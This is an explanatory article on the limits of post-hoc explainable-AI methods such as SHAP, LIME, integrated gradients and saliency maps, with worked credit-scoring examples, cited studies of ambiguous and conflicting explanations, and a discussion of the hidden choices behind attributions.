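# The limits of explainable AI: ambiguous explanations and more information than people can use

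## What explanations of single predictions are and how they are made

Explainable AI is the field that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. A machine-learning model is a program that uses many past examples to work out its own rule for turning inputs into predictions. Older programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical system from the early 1970s, could list the hand-written rules that had led to a diagnosis. A model trained on data usually has no such list, so much of the field has turned to separate procedures that explain a prediction after the model has made it.

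Lending is a standard example. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, describes a typical arrangement in which a bank's system predicts a risk score for each applicant, the bank lends if the score is below 0.5, and another method generates an explanation for the customer. The system might be a gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, too many for anyone to read a reason from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a bank in this position could still offer a refused applicant: the feature that a simplified copy of the model ranks highest, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards.

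Which of these explanations is useful depends on who is asking for it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives three aims for the applicant, which are to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. The loan officer has to decide whether to act on this particular score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) calls this trusting a prediction, which it distinguishes from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Trusting the model is closer to the concern of developers, who use explanations to debug, choose features and improve the training data (*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with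 the outcome. A developer would miss that fault by looking only at accuracy figures, but would see it at once on finding "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction.

Regulators want evidence that lenders obey the law, and European Union law now requires lenders to explain automated credit assessments. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, identifies Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive as the central provision. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer has a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. The EU's AI Act also contains a right to explanation, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so the directive governs explanations of credit assessments. Regulation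 Tomorrow (2023) reported that member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026.

The loan-approval assistant in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses different methods to answer different questions. A user who asks why the applicant failed gets the smallest change to the profile that would alter the result. A user who asks "what if?" enters new values and sees a new prediction. A user who asks how a feature influences creditworthiness gets a chart.

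### The basic distinctions

A bank can avoid the second procedure by choosing an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple or structured enough for a person to read directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for such models and describes them as constrained in form. For instance, a model may be limited to a few inputs, or its output may have to rise whenever a certain input rises. Górski's example is logistic regression, a formula that gives each input, such as age, income or existing liabilities, a fixed weight. The formula is the complete model, though reading it takes some training.

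A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. It usually explains a *black box*, which Rudin uses to mean a function that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or kept secret by its owner.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *global explanation* describes the model's overall behaviour, such as how much weight yearly income carries across all applications. A *local explanation* concerns one prediction, such as this applicant's refusal. The two can differ, since a feature that matters a great deal across the population may have played no part in a given case. Most of the methods in this section are local. Many of them produce a *feature attribution*, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input features by assigning each one a number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,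 2026), a survey of such methods, treats attribution as one narrow kind of explanation, alongside explanations by example, rule or counterfactual.

An explanation can be good in two separate senses. *Faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the model computes, and *plausibility* is how well it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a text generator that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will tend to sound right because the training rewards that, but nothing ties them to the workings of the model whose decisions they describe. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. For example, a complete printout of a model's several hundred decision trees would be perfectly faithful but would convince no one.

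### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in 2016, approximates a complex model near a single input with a simpler one. It first describes the input in terms a person can follow, such as which words are present in a document. It then generates many copies with some of those elements removed, runs each through the complex model and records the outputs. LIME fits a linear model (a weighted sum) to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and limiting how many elements the sum can use. The weights in the sum are the explanation. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

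One test of this method used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, the explanation consisted largely of words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation let a developer see that the model relied on an accidental pattern in the dataset.

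SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and what they share out is the gap between the prediction for this applicant and the average prediction. Suppose someone reveals the applicant's features one at a time. With each new feature the expected prediction moves, and the feature just revealed takes the credit for the move. How large the move is will generally depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP goes through every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

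φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the move in the prediction when feature *i* joins the features already in S. The first bracket is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*: there are |S|! ways to arrange the ones before it and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after. The term v(S) is the *value function*, the rule for what the model's output counts as when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given those features, though other rules are possible.

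The argument for the Shapley formula over other ways of sharing credit is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of a base value plus one number per feature, and require three properties. The base value and the numbers must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must receive zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's number must not fall (consistency). For a given value function, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three.

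### A SHAP calculation by hand

Suppose a lending model has two yes/no features, low income and high debt. Each is true of half the applicants, and the two are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. The risk score is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. This model is simple enough to understand without an explanation, which makes it easy to check the result. An applicant with a low income and high debt scores 1 and is refused.

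The formula needs the value function for each of the four possible sets of known features.

- With nothing known, the four combinations of the two features are equally likely and only one of them scores 1, so the expected score is 1/4 = 0.25. This is the average score over all applicants.
- With only the low income known, debt is still high half the time, so the expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
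- With only the high debt known, the same reasoning gives 0.5.
- With both known, the score is 1.

There are two orders in which to reveal the features.

| Order | Credit to low income | Credit to high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Debt first, then income | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The formula gives the same answer. With M = 2, the empty set has weight 0! × 1! / 2! = 1/2, and the set that contains only the other feature has weight 1! × 0! / 2! = 1/2. Low income therefore receives 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.375, and so does high debt. The average score and the two values add up to the prediction, 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.

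These values apply only to this applicant. A second applicant with a low income but little debt scores 0. Revealing the low income first raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.25. Revealing it second changes nothing, because little debt has already brought the score to 0. Low income therefore receives the average, 0.125. Little debt contributes −0.25 if revealed first and −0.5 if revealed second, so it receives −0.375. The initial expected score and the two values again add up exactly to the applicant's score (0.25 + 0.125 − 0.375 = 0), but low income counts for 0.125 here, compared with 0.375 for the first applicant.

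In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) used almost the same example to test whether SHAP divides credit as people intuitively would. They showed 34 people, recruited online without regard to expertise, a small decision tree for the risk of a disease. The average risk was 20, and a person with both fever and cough had a risk of 80. When asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, participants most often split them equally, as SHAP does. Fewer gave more to fever, the symptom at the top of the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough. The study was small and the tree very simple, but people do seem to expect an equal split when two features matter only in combination.

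### Gradients, counterfactuals and rules

For neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple numerical operations, a quicker method uses the gradient. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image classifiers. Close to a given image, the score for a class such as "dog" behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the gradient as the weights. The method takes the size of the gradient at each pixel (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels) and displays the results as an overlay called a *saliency map*. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

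A gradient measures a function's sensitivity at only one point, so it can be zero at an input even if the function rose on the way there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient attributes none of the output to the input that produced it. The paper's method, integrated gradients, starts from a *reference* (which the paper calls a baseline), usually an all-black picture for images, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages each feature's gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average of 0.5 times the change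 of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed input that would have received a different decision, and it contains no attribution. In Wachter and her co-authors' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. A search procedure finds such explanations by looking for the smallest change to the input that flips the model's output. A decision often has several counterfactuals. The applicant in the worked example has two, since either a higher income or a lower debt would have brought the score to 0. Wachter and colleagues suggest that offering a varied set may help more than offering only the closest one, because what a person can change differs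 from case to case. Górski makes the same point with an applicant who cannot become younger but can cancel some credit cards. Explanations that name a step the person could take are called *actionable recourse*.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with an if-then rule, called an anchor, whose conditions hold for the input and are enough, with high probability, to fix the prediction whatever the other features are. A rule's precision is the share of cases meeting its conditions that get the same prediction, and it must be at least 0.95. Its coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the single condition that raises the estimated precision most, until the rule is precise enough. For the refused applicant above, "low income" alone has a precision of only 0.5, so the search would continue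 to "low income and high debt", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. On real data from the Lending Club website, with a model of 400 boosted trees, one anchor for the prediction "bad loan" was a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or below.

### Why these methods spread

LIME, anchors and the general-purpose version of SHAP are *model-agnostic*, meaning that they only need to feed inputs to a model and read its outputs. Ribeiro and his co-authors valued this partly because many of the best classifiers of the time were not interpretable, and partly because a developer could compare quite different models in the same way, including ones that did not exist yet.

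The other attraction is that the model doesn't have to change. Lundberg and Lee present their work as a response to a conflict between accuracy and interpretability that large datasets had made worse. The most accurate models were often ones that even experts struggled to interpret, and some users accepted a less accurate linear model because they could understand it. With a post-hoc method, the bank keeps its several hundred trees and their accuracy, and adds the explanation afterwards. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the same two reasons why the approach is intuitively appealing.

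Wachter and her co-authors also point out that companies have an interest in keeping the details of their algorithms secret, and a lender can give a customer a counterfactual without revealing them. Software has made explanations much easier to produce. The number of feature sets in the SHAP formula doubles with every added feature, so direct calculation is infeasible for a large model, but Lundberg and colleagues found a way to compute exact values for tree ensembles in a fraction of a second. Their algorithm became part of XGBoost and LightGBM, two standard programs for building boosted trees, so a developer who trains a credit model with either one can get SHAP values from the same package.

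## How one explanation can be read in several ways

An explanation is ambiguous when it is computed correctly but supports conclusions that cannot all be true. Ambiguity is harder to notice than a contradiction between two methods, because the reader has only one explanation and often no sign that it could mean something else.

An explanation can be ambiguous in at least four ways. Two models that behave differently can yield the same explanation. The numbers in an explanation may depend on choices the reader hasn't been told about. A saliency map can mark part of an image without showing what in that part mattered. And a reader can mistake a correct statement about a model for a statement about the world.

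### Same numbers, different models

In the worked example, a refused applicant with a low income and high debt received a SHAP value of 0.375 for each problem. The model scored 1 for applicants with both problems and 0 for everyone else, so call it the both-needed model. Suppose the bank had trained an additive model instead, whose score is

−0.5 + 0.75 × (number of problems)

An applicant with no problems scores −0.5, an applicant with one scores 0.25, and an applicant with both scores 1. (The score only ranks applicants, so it may be negative.) A quarter of applicants have no problems, half have one and a quarter have both, so the average score is 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, the same as under the both-needed model. Learning that the applicant has a low income raises the expected number of problems from 1 to 1.5, which adds 0.375 to the expected score. Learning of the high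 debt adds another 0.375. The complete SHAP explanation is therefore 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1, as before.

Now suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.2, and the applicant pays off the debt.

| Applicant | Both-needed model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debt | 1, refusal | 1, refusal |
| Low income only | 0, loan | 0.25, refusal |
| High debt only | 0, loan | 0.25, refusal |
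| Neither | 0, loan | −0.5, loan |

The both-needed model approves the applicant's loan, while the additive model refuses it again. The applicant could not have worked out from the SHAP values which result to expect. They would also have needed to know the bank's cutoff, because both models would have approved the loan at a cutoff of 0.5.

The difference disappears because SHAP averages over the orders in which features can be revealed. In the both-needed model, a problem gets 0.25 if revealed first and 0.5 if revealed second, which averages to 0.375. In the additive model, it gets 0.375 either way. Averaging removes the information that the two problems matter only together. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses this lost information as Shapley residuals. In a widely used version of SHAP, the residuals capture interactions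 between features, such as a term that multiplies one feature by another. The both-needed model consists entirely of such a term.

Günther and colleagues consider the set of all functions that share this prediction and this explanation. The reader knows that the bank's model is in the set, but not which function it is. For decision trees of unlimited depth, the paper proves that the explanation does not narrow down the model's predictions on other inputs any further than the prediction alone does.

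Standard boosting software could produce either model. A single tree that splits on income and then on debt can represent the both-needed model, and a sum of two trees that split once each can represent the additive one. The explanation for a second applicant, with a low income but little debt, would tell the models apart, because low income receives 0.125 under the both-needed model and 0.375 under the additive one. A developer can look up that second explanation, but a customer normally sees only their own.

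### Choices that the reader cannot see

Even for a fixed model, "SHAP value" can refer to more than one number. Suppose a model uses only feature A and scores 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Feature B is an exact copy of A, perhaps the same missed payment recorded by a second credit bureau, and both are true for half of all applicants. What SHAP values should A and B get for an applicant who scores 1?

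The answer depends on the value function. *Conditional SHAP* averages the output over people who share the applicant's known features. Everyone with B also has A, so knowing B alone sets the expected score at 1. *Interventional SHAP* keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, ignoring any connection between the two groups of features. If only B is known, A is still true half the time, so the expected score stays at 0.5.

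| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of A** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of B** | **0** | **0.25** |

The conditional rule credits 0.5 to whichever feature comes first and nothing to the other, so A and B average 0.25 each. The interventional rule credits the full 0.5 to A. A reader who sees only the conditional result could conclude that the model relies on both features equally, while one who sees only the interventional result could conclude that it ignores B.

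*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to argue for the interventional rule. The paper argues that a program's inputs cause its output in a technical sense, whatever causes what outside the computer. To measure the effect of one input, one should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they normally do. An input that the program never reads should then get a score of zero, though the conditional rule may give it a nonzero one.

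The usual objection to the interventional rule is that it has to run the model on applicants who do not exist, those with B but not A, to find the expected score when only B is known. This is harmless if the model uses only A. But a complex model was not trained on any such applicants, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary.

The way SHAP is computed has added to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute and gives the same result when features are independent. Income and debt were independent in the worked example, so the choice made no difference there. According to Sarpong and Commey, the tree version of SHAP now offers an interventional option and one that approximates the conditional rule, and the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated. Features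 in credit data usually are correlated. For example, age, length of time as a customer and account balance tend to rise together.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) say in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of rule depends on the question. If a bank's customer wants to know what drove the bank's model, the explanation should be true to the model, which favours the interventional rule. If a biologist wants to know which genes are related to a drug's effect, and the model is only a tool for finding out, the explanation should be true to the data.

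One lending experiment used a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. It ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to the population average, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted odds of default far more than following the conditional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how far the score moves when the feature is set to the average. The experiment confirms that interventional values track what the model does, but it is not evidence against using conditional values for other purposes.

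Conditional values did better in the biological test. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. They also used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional SHAP gave BMI no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some, because BMI is correlated with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help to detect bias, since a model that excludes a sensitive characteristic may still track it through other features. Both results are correct, because the model does not use BMI but BMI does carry information about its predictions. A reader who sees only a bar labelled "BMI" could easily confuse these two facts.

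A similar question arose over COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether someone will be arrested again. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history in all the datasets her group had studied. A model can therefore use race to approximate a program's predictions even if the program doesn't use race. ProPublica's model could not show which features COMPAS used, though this doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair.

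The reference, the point of comparison for an attribution, causes the same sort of problem. Sarpong and Commey work through the product of two features, which is the both-needed model again. If the reference is an applicant with neither problem, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to low income and 0.5 to high debt. If the reference is an applicant with the same low income but little debt, high debt gets 1 and low income gets 0, because the two applicants' incomes don't differ. If the reference is the average applicant, as in the worked example, SHAP gives each problem 0.375. These are all correct answers to slightly different questions, such as "why me and not a person with no problems?" and "why me and not my colleague on the same salary?"

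The choice of reference can greatly change the explanation of a real model's prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which integrated gradients, applied to the same model and input, could give most features opposite signs depending on whether the reference was all zeros or the average input. The same feature could therefore seem to count for the prediction with one reference and against it with the other.

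The value function and the reference are two of five choices that Sarpong and Commey identify as hidden in most published attributions.

| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP can average over similar people or over everyone |
| Reference | The point of comparison | Integrated gradients can start from a black image or a blurred one |
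| Path | The route from the reference to the input | The image can brighten evenly or sharpen from a blur |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME can weight only close copies or more distant ones too |
| Conservation rule | How a method divides the score as it works back through a network | A method can give extra weight to positive contributions |

Even when the start and end points are fixed, the path between them affects how credit for the score is divided. Consider a path from an applicant with neither problem to one with both, where income changes first and debt second. The score stays at 0 while income changes because debt is not yet high, so high debt gets the full credit of 1. A straight line that changes both together splits the credit equally.

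The conservation rule applies to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a network's output score and distributes it backward, layer by layer, to the inputs. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, and the total must stay the same. Many ways of dividing a share keep the total the same, and each can produce a different explanation.

### Where the model responded, but not to what

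In 2018 Rudin published a picture of a dog with two saliency maps, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps looked essentially the same. She pointed out that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and that researchers often showed only the map for the correct label, so readers couldn't see that a wrong label had an equally convincing map.

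In a medical case from 2021, a system classified a chest X-ray as pneumonia, and its heat map covered a large part of one quadrant of a lung. Ghassemi and colleagues, whose *Lancet Digital Health* article is quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, observed that a clinician could not tell what in that area had mattered. It might have been an opacity in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture left by the imaging process. The clinician would have reason to take seriously a prediction based on an opacity and to ignore one based on a leftover texture. They added that people tend to assume the system relied on whatever they would have looked at themselves. If so, two doctors with different expectations could both think the map supported their own view.

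Image models have improved a great deal since these examples, but a more accurate model doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a map still shows only positions and intensities, without describing what was there.

A bright region may not have mattered to the task, although a well-known result from 2019 seemed to show that such regions do. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier that told horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the model could use it as a shortcut. But the map might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both classes.

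In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue for telling them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

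Networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. They scored 0.92 on new images with the same pattern (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the useless watermark scored about 0.89 on every kind of test image.

The researchers then explained the same test pictures, with and without a watermark, using five attribution methods. They divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it. The increase appeared whether a network had learned to use the watermark, had learned that it was useless, or had never seen one. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Among the networks trained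 with a watermark, whether it had been useful or useless in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

A follow-up test reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same to a person and the networks did equally well, but three of the five methods, including integrated gradients, mostly gave the watermark less importance than before. This is expected of integrated gradients because it multiplies by each pixel's distance from the reference. If the reference is zero, as it often is, pixels with small numbers can receive little credit whatever they depict.

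Clark and colleagues got a similar result with overall lightness, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to the lightness channel for brighter test images and less for darker ones, regardless of how useful lightness had been in training. The exception was deconvolution, an older method that works backwards through the network.

The study covered only one standard network design with default settings, and it did not measure how much importance the cats and dogs themselves received. The useful watermark also got slightly more importance than the useless one under every method, so training had some effect on the explanations. A map that highlights a watermark isn't necessarily wrong, since the network may well react to a bright shape, or even have learned to subtract it. But the same map is consistent with both "the output is sensitive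 to these pixels" and "the model uses the watermark to recognise dogs", and only the second would be a reason to retrain the model. The experiment revealed the shortcut through the drop in accuracy when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

Explanations of text models can be similarly ambiguous. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and its successor ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the models performed at chance level. Yet the explanation methods gave their highest scores to some positions and items more often than others. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients was more even about position but preferred full stops to commas. Some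 of this bias may come from the models' earlier training. Whatever its source, a user who saw the first word highlighted could not assume that the word was evidence for the label.

### The model and the world

Suppose "number of credit cards" has a large positive SHAP value for a refused applicant. A data scientist might correctly conclude that the cards helped to push the model's score above average. An economist might conclude that having many cards causes people to default, and the applicant might decide to cancel a few and apply again, but the SHAP value doesn't justify either response.

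Janzing and colleagues distinguish a program's inputs from the real features behind them. Typing a different number of cards into the form changes the input and may change the score, but it doesn't change the applicant's finances. An attribution concerns only the form and the score, so a claim about what in the applicant's finances causes default needs separate evidence.

The numbers can mislead even as advice about the score. One misreading that Sarpong and Commey found in published work is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. This fails in the both-needed model, where high debt has a SHAP value of 0.375 but paying off the debt lowers the score by 1. In the additive model, paying it off lowers the score by 0.75.

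In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% misread the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. Typically, these papers described a positive SHAP value as a "facilitative effect" on the outcome, or recommended choosing features with positive average values because these would improve it. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. People coded the papers with help from a language model and then settled the disagreements. The exact figure deserves less weight than the general picture, because the line between loose wording and a real error is a matter of judgement.

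Treating an explanation of a model as a description of the data may often do little harm, because the two usually match, but sometimes they differ widely. Wang and colleagues tested how well they match on 81 simulated datasets whose true relationships they knew. They trained the best model they could find for each dataset, then checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of each main feature's effect and the ranking of features by importance. Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on some datasets the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5, and LIME sometimes got the directions right only about half the time, no better than chance.

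A researcher with real data has no true answer to compare an explanation with, and so cannot easily tell whether it is accurate. High model accuracy was necessary for a good match between explanation and truth but did not guarantee one, partly because equally accurate models can give different explanations. Correlated features weakened the match most. Wang and her co-authors conclude that researchers can use SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses but should test them by other means. That seems right, and the methods are still useful because a surprising attribution can be a good reason to run an experiment.

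### How much stating the assumptions helps

Sarpong and Commey reply, reasonably, to much of this by arguing that when two references give two attributions, neither is wrong, because each answers its own question. In their view, dependence on the reference is a failure only when researchers do not say which one they used, or when they present the result as the single correct answer. They propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. Researchers would report the model and the exact output under study, what counts as a feature, the reference, the value function, and the path or sampling method. They would also report the properties that the method satisfies, the approximation error, tests of whether the explanation depends on the model and stays stable, and any known problems that may apply.

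Stating the hidden choices resolves the ambiguity they cause. For example, labelling the numbers "interventional" or "conditional" removes the disagreement about features A and B. A clear statement that the numbers describe a model would also make it harder to present them as causes, though the reader still has to understand and heed it. A refused customer may get little from the words "interventional value function", so a bank would do better to write "compared with our average applicant, and based only on what our model uses".

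The checklist helps less with the other two problems. Even a fully documented heat map of a lung doesn't show what in the lung mattered. The both-needed and additive models had the same features, population, value function and reference, so a bank could complete those items identically for both. The applicant would still not know whether paying off the debt was enough. The bank could answer that question by running the model on the same applicant without the debt and telling them whether the loan would be approved.

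## When methods, or equally good models, contradict each other

Two explanations of the same decision can contradict each other. A bank's data scientist might explain a refusal with both LIME and SHAP, and find that LIME ranks low income first while SHAP ranks high debt first. Or the bank might retrain its model on the same data and get one that is just as accurate, but find that the largest SHAP value for the same applicant has moved from income to debt.

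When LIME and SHAP give different explanations of the same model, the difference must come from the methods or their settings. But if SHAP gives different results for two models, the models themselves may work differently. A comparison that changes both the method and the model cannot separate these causes.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) named the conflict between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2022. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists, 84% of whom regularly met conflicting explanations in their work. The interviewees said two methods disagreed if they picked different top features, ranked the same features differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. Sometimes the interviewees cared only about the relative order of a few features, such as salary and credit score.

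The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods produce the following attributions for a refused applicant. A positive number means that the feature raises the risk score, and the attributions for all other features are close to zero.

| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.30 (1st) | −0.35 (1st) |
| Income | +0.25 (2nd) | +0.10 (3rd) |
| Debt | +0.20 (3rd) | +0.25 (2nd) |

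The six measures give these results for the top three features:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features on both lists | 3/3 = 1 |
| Sign agreement | Features on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |
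| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Age comes first on both lists but with different signs, so it counts towards rank agreement but not sign agreement. Income and debt have matching signs but swap places. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of features, which here is 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Because the same two explanations agree completely on one measure and not at all on another, a claim that methods "disagree" means little without naming the measure used.

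Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Four of the methods were LIME, the general-purpose version of SHAP, the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The other two were *gradient times input*, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, and *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. The datasets covered criminal defendants (the COMPAS data, with seven features), German credit applicants, news articles and photographs.

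The methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning they tended to order the features in opposite ways. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. This test is strict, because moving one word up the list can break several matches. On a looser test that ignores position, gradient times input and the plain gradient shared 61% of their top words.

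The photographs produced both the strongest and the weakest agreement between methods. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole segments of each picture, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. The researchers suggest that the size of the scored units makes a large difference. This is plausible, but the two comparisons also involved different methods, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from unit size.

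The models were small by current standards. But disagreement was about as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, or stronger, so there is little reason to expect larger models to remove it.

### How practitioners chose

The same team ran an online study with 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions and said which explanation they would rely on if the two disagreed. The researchers chose pairs that disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't measure how often people encounter such conflicts.

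Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts in which it appeared, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently its paper had come out. Another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and 32% were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. For example, one participant favoured an explanation because prior convictions and length of stay in jail seemed important.

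Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, which can defeat the purpose of explaining a model. If a network relies on something it shouldn't, the faithful explanation will look strange, and a person who trusts their intuition will discard it. But one participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data.

Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered conflicting explanations in it. Half of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as "picking their favorite method", and another 36% were unsure what to do. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, but these participants had at least a year's experience as data scientists, and few of them had a principled way to choose.

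### Whether the methods answer the same question

Many of these conflicts may be only apparent. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their hidden choices, such as the value function and the reference. Otherwise, they say, the methods compute different quantities and should be expected to disagree.

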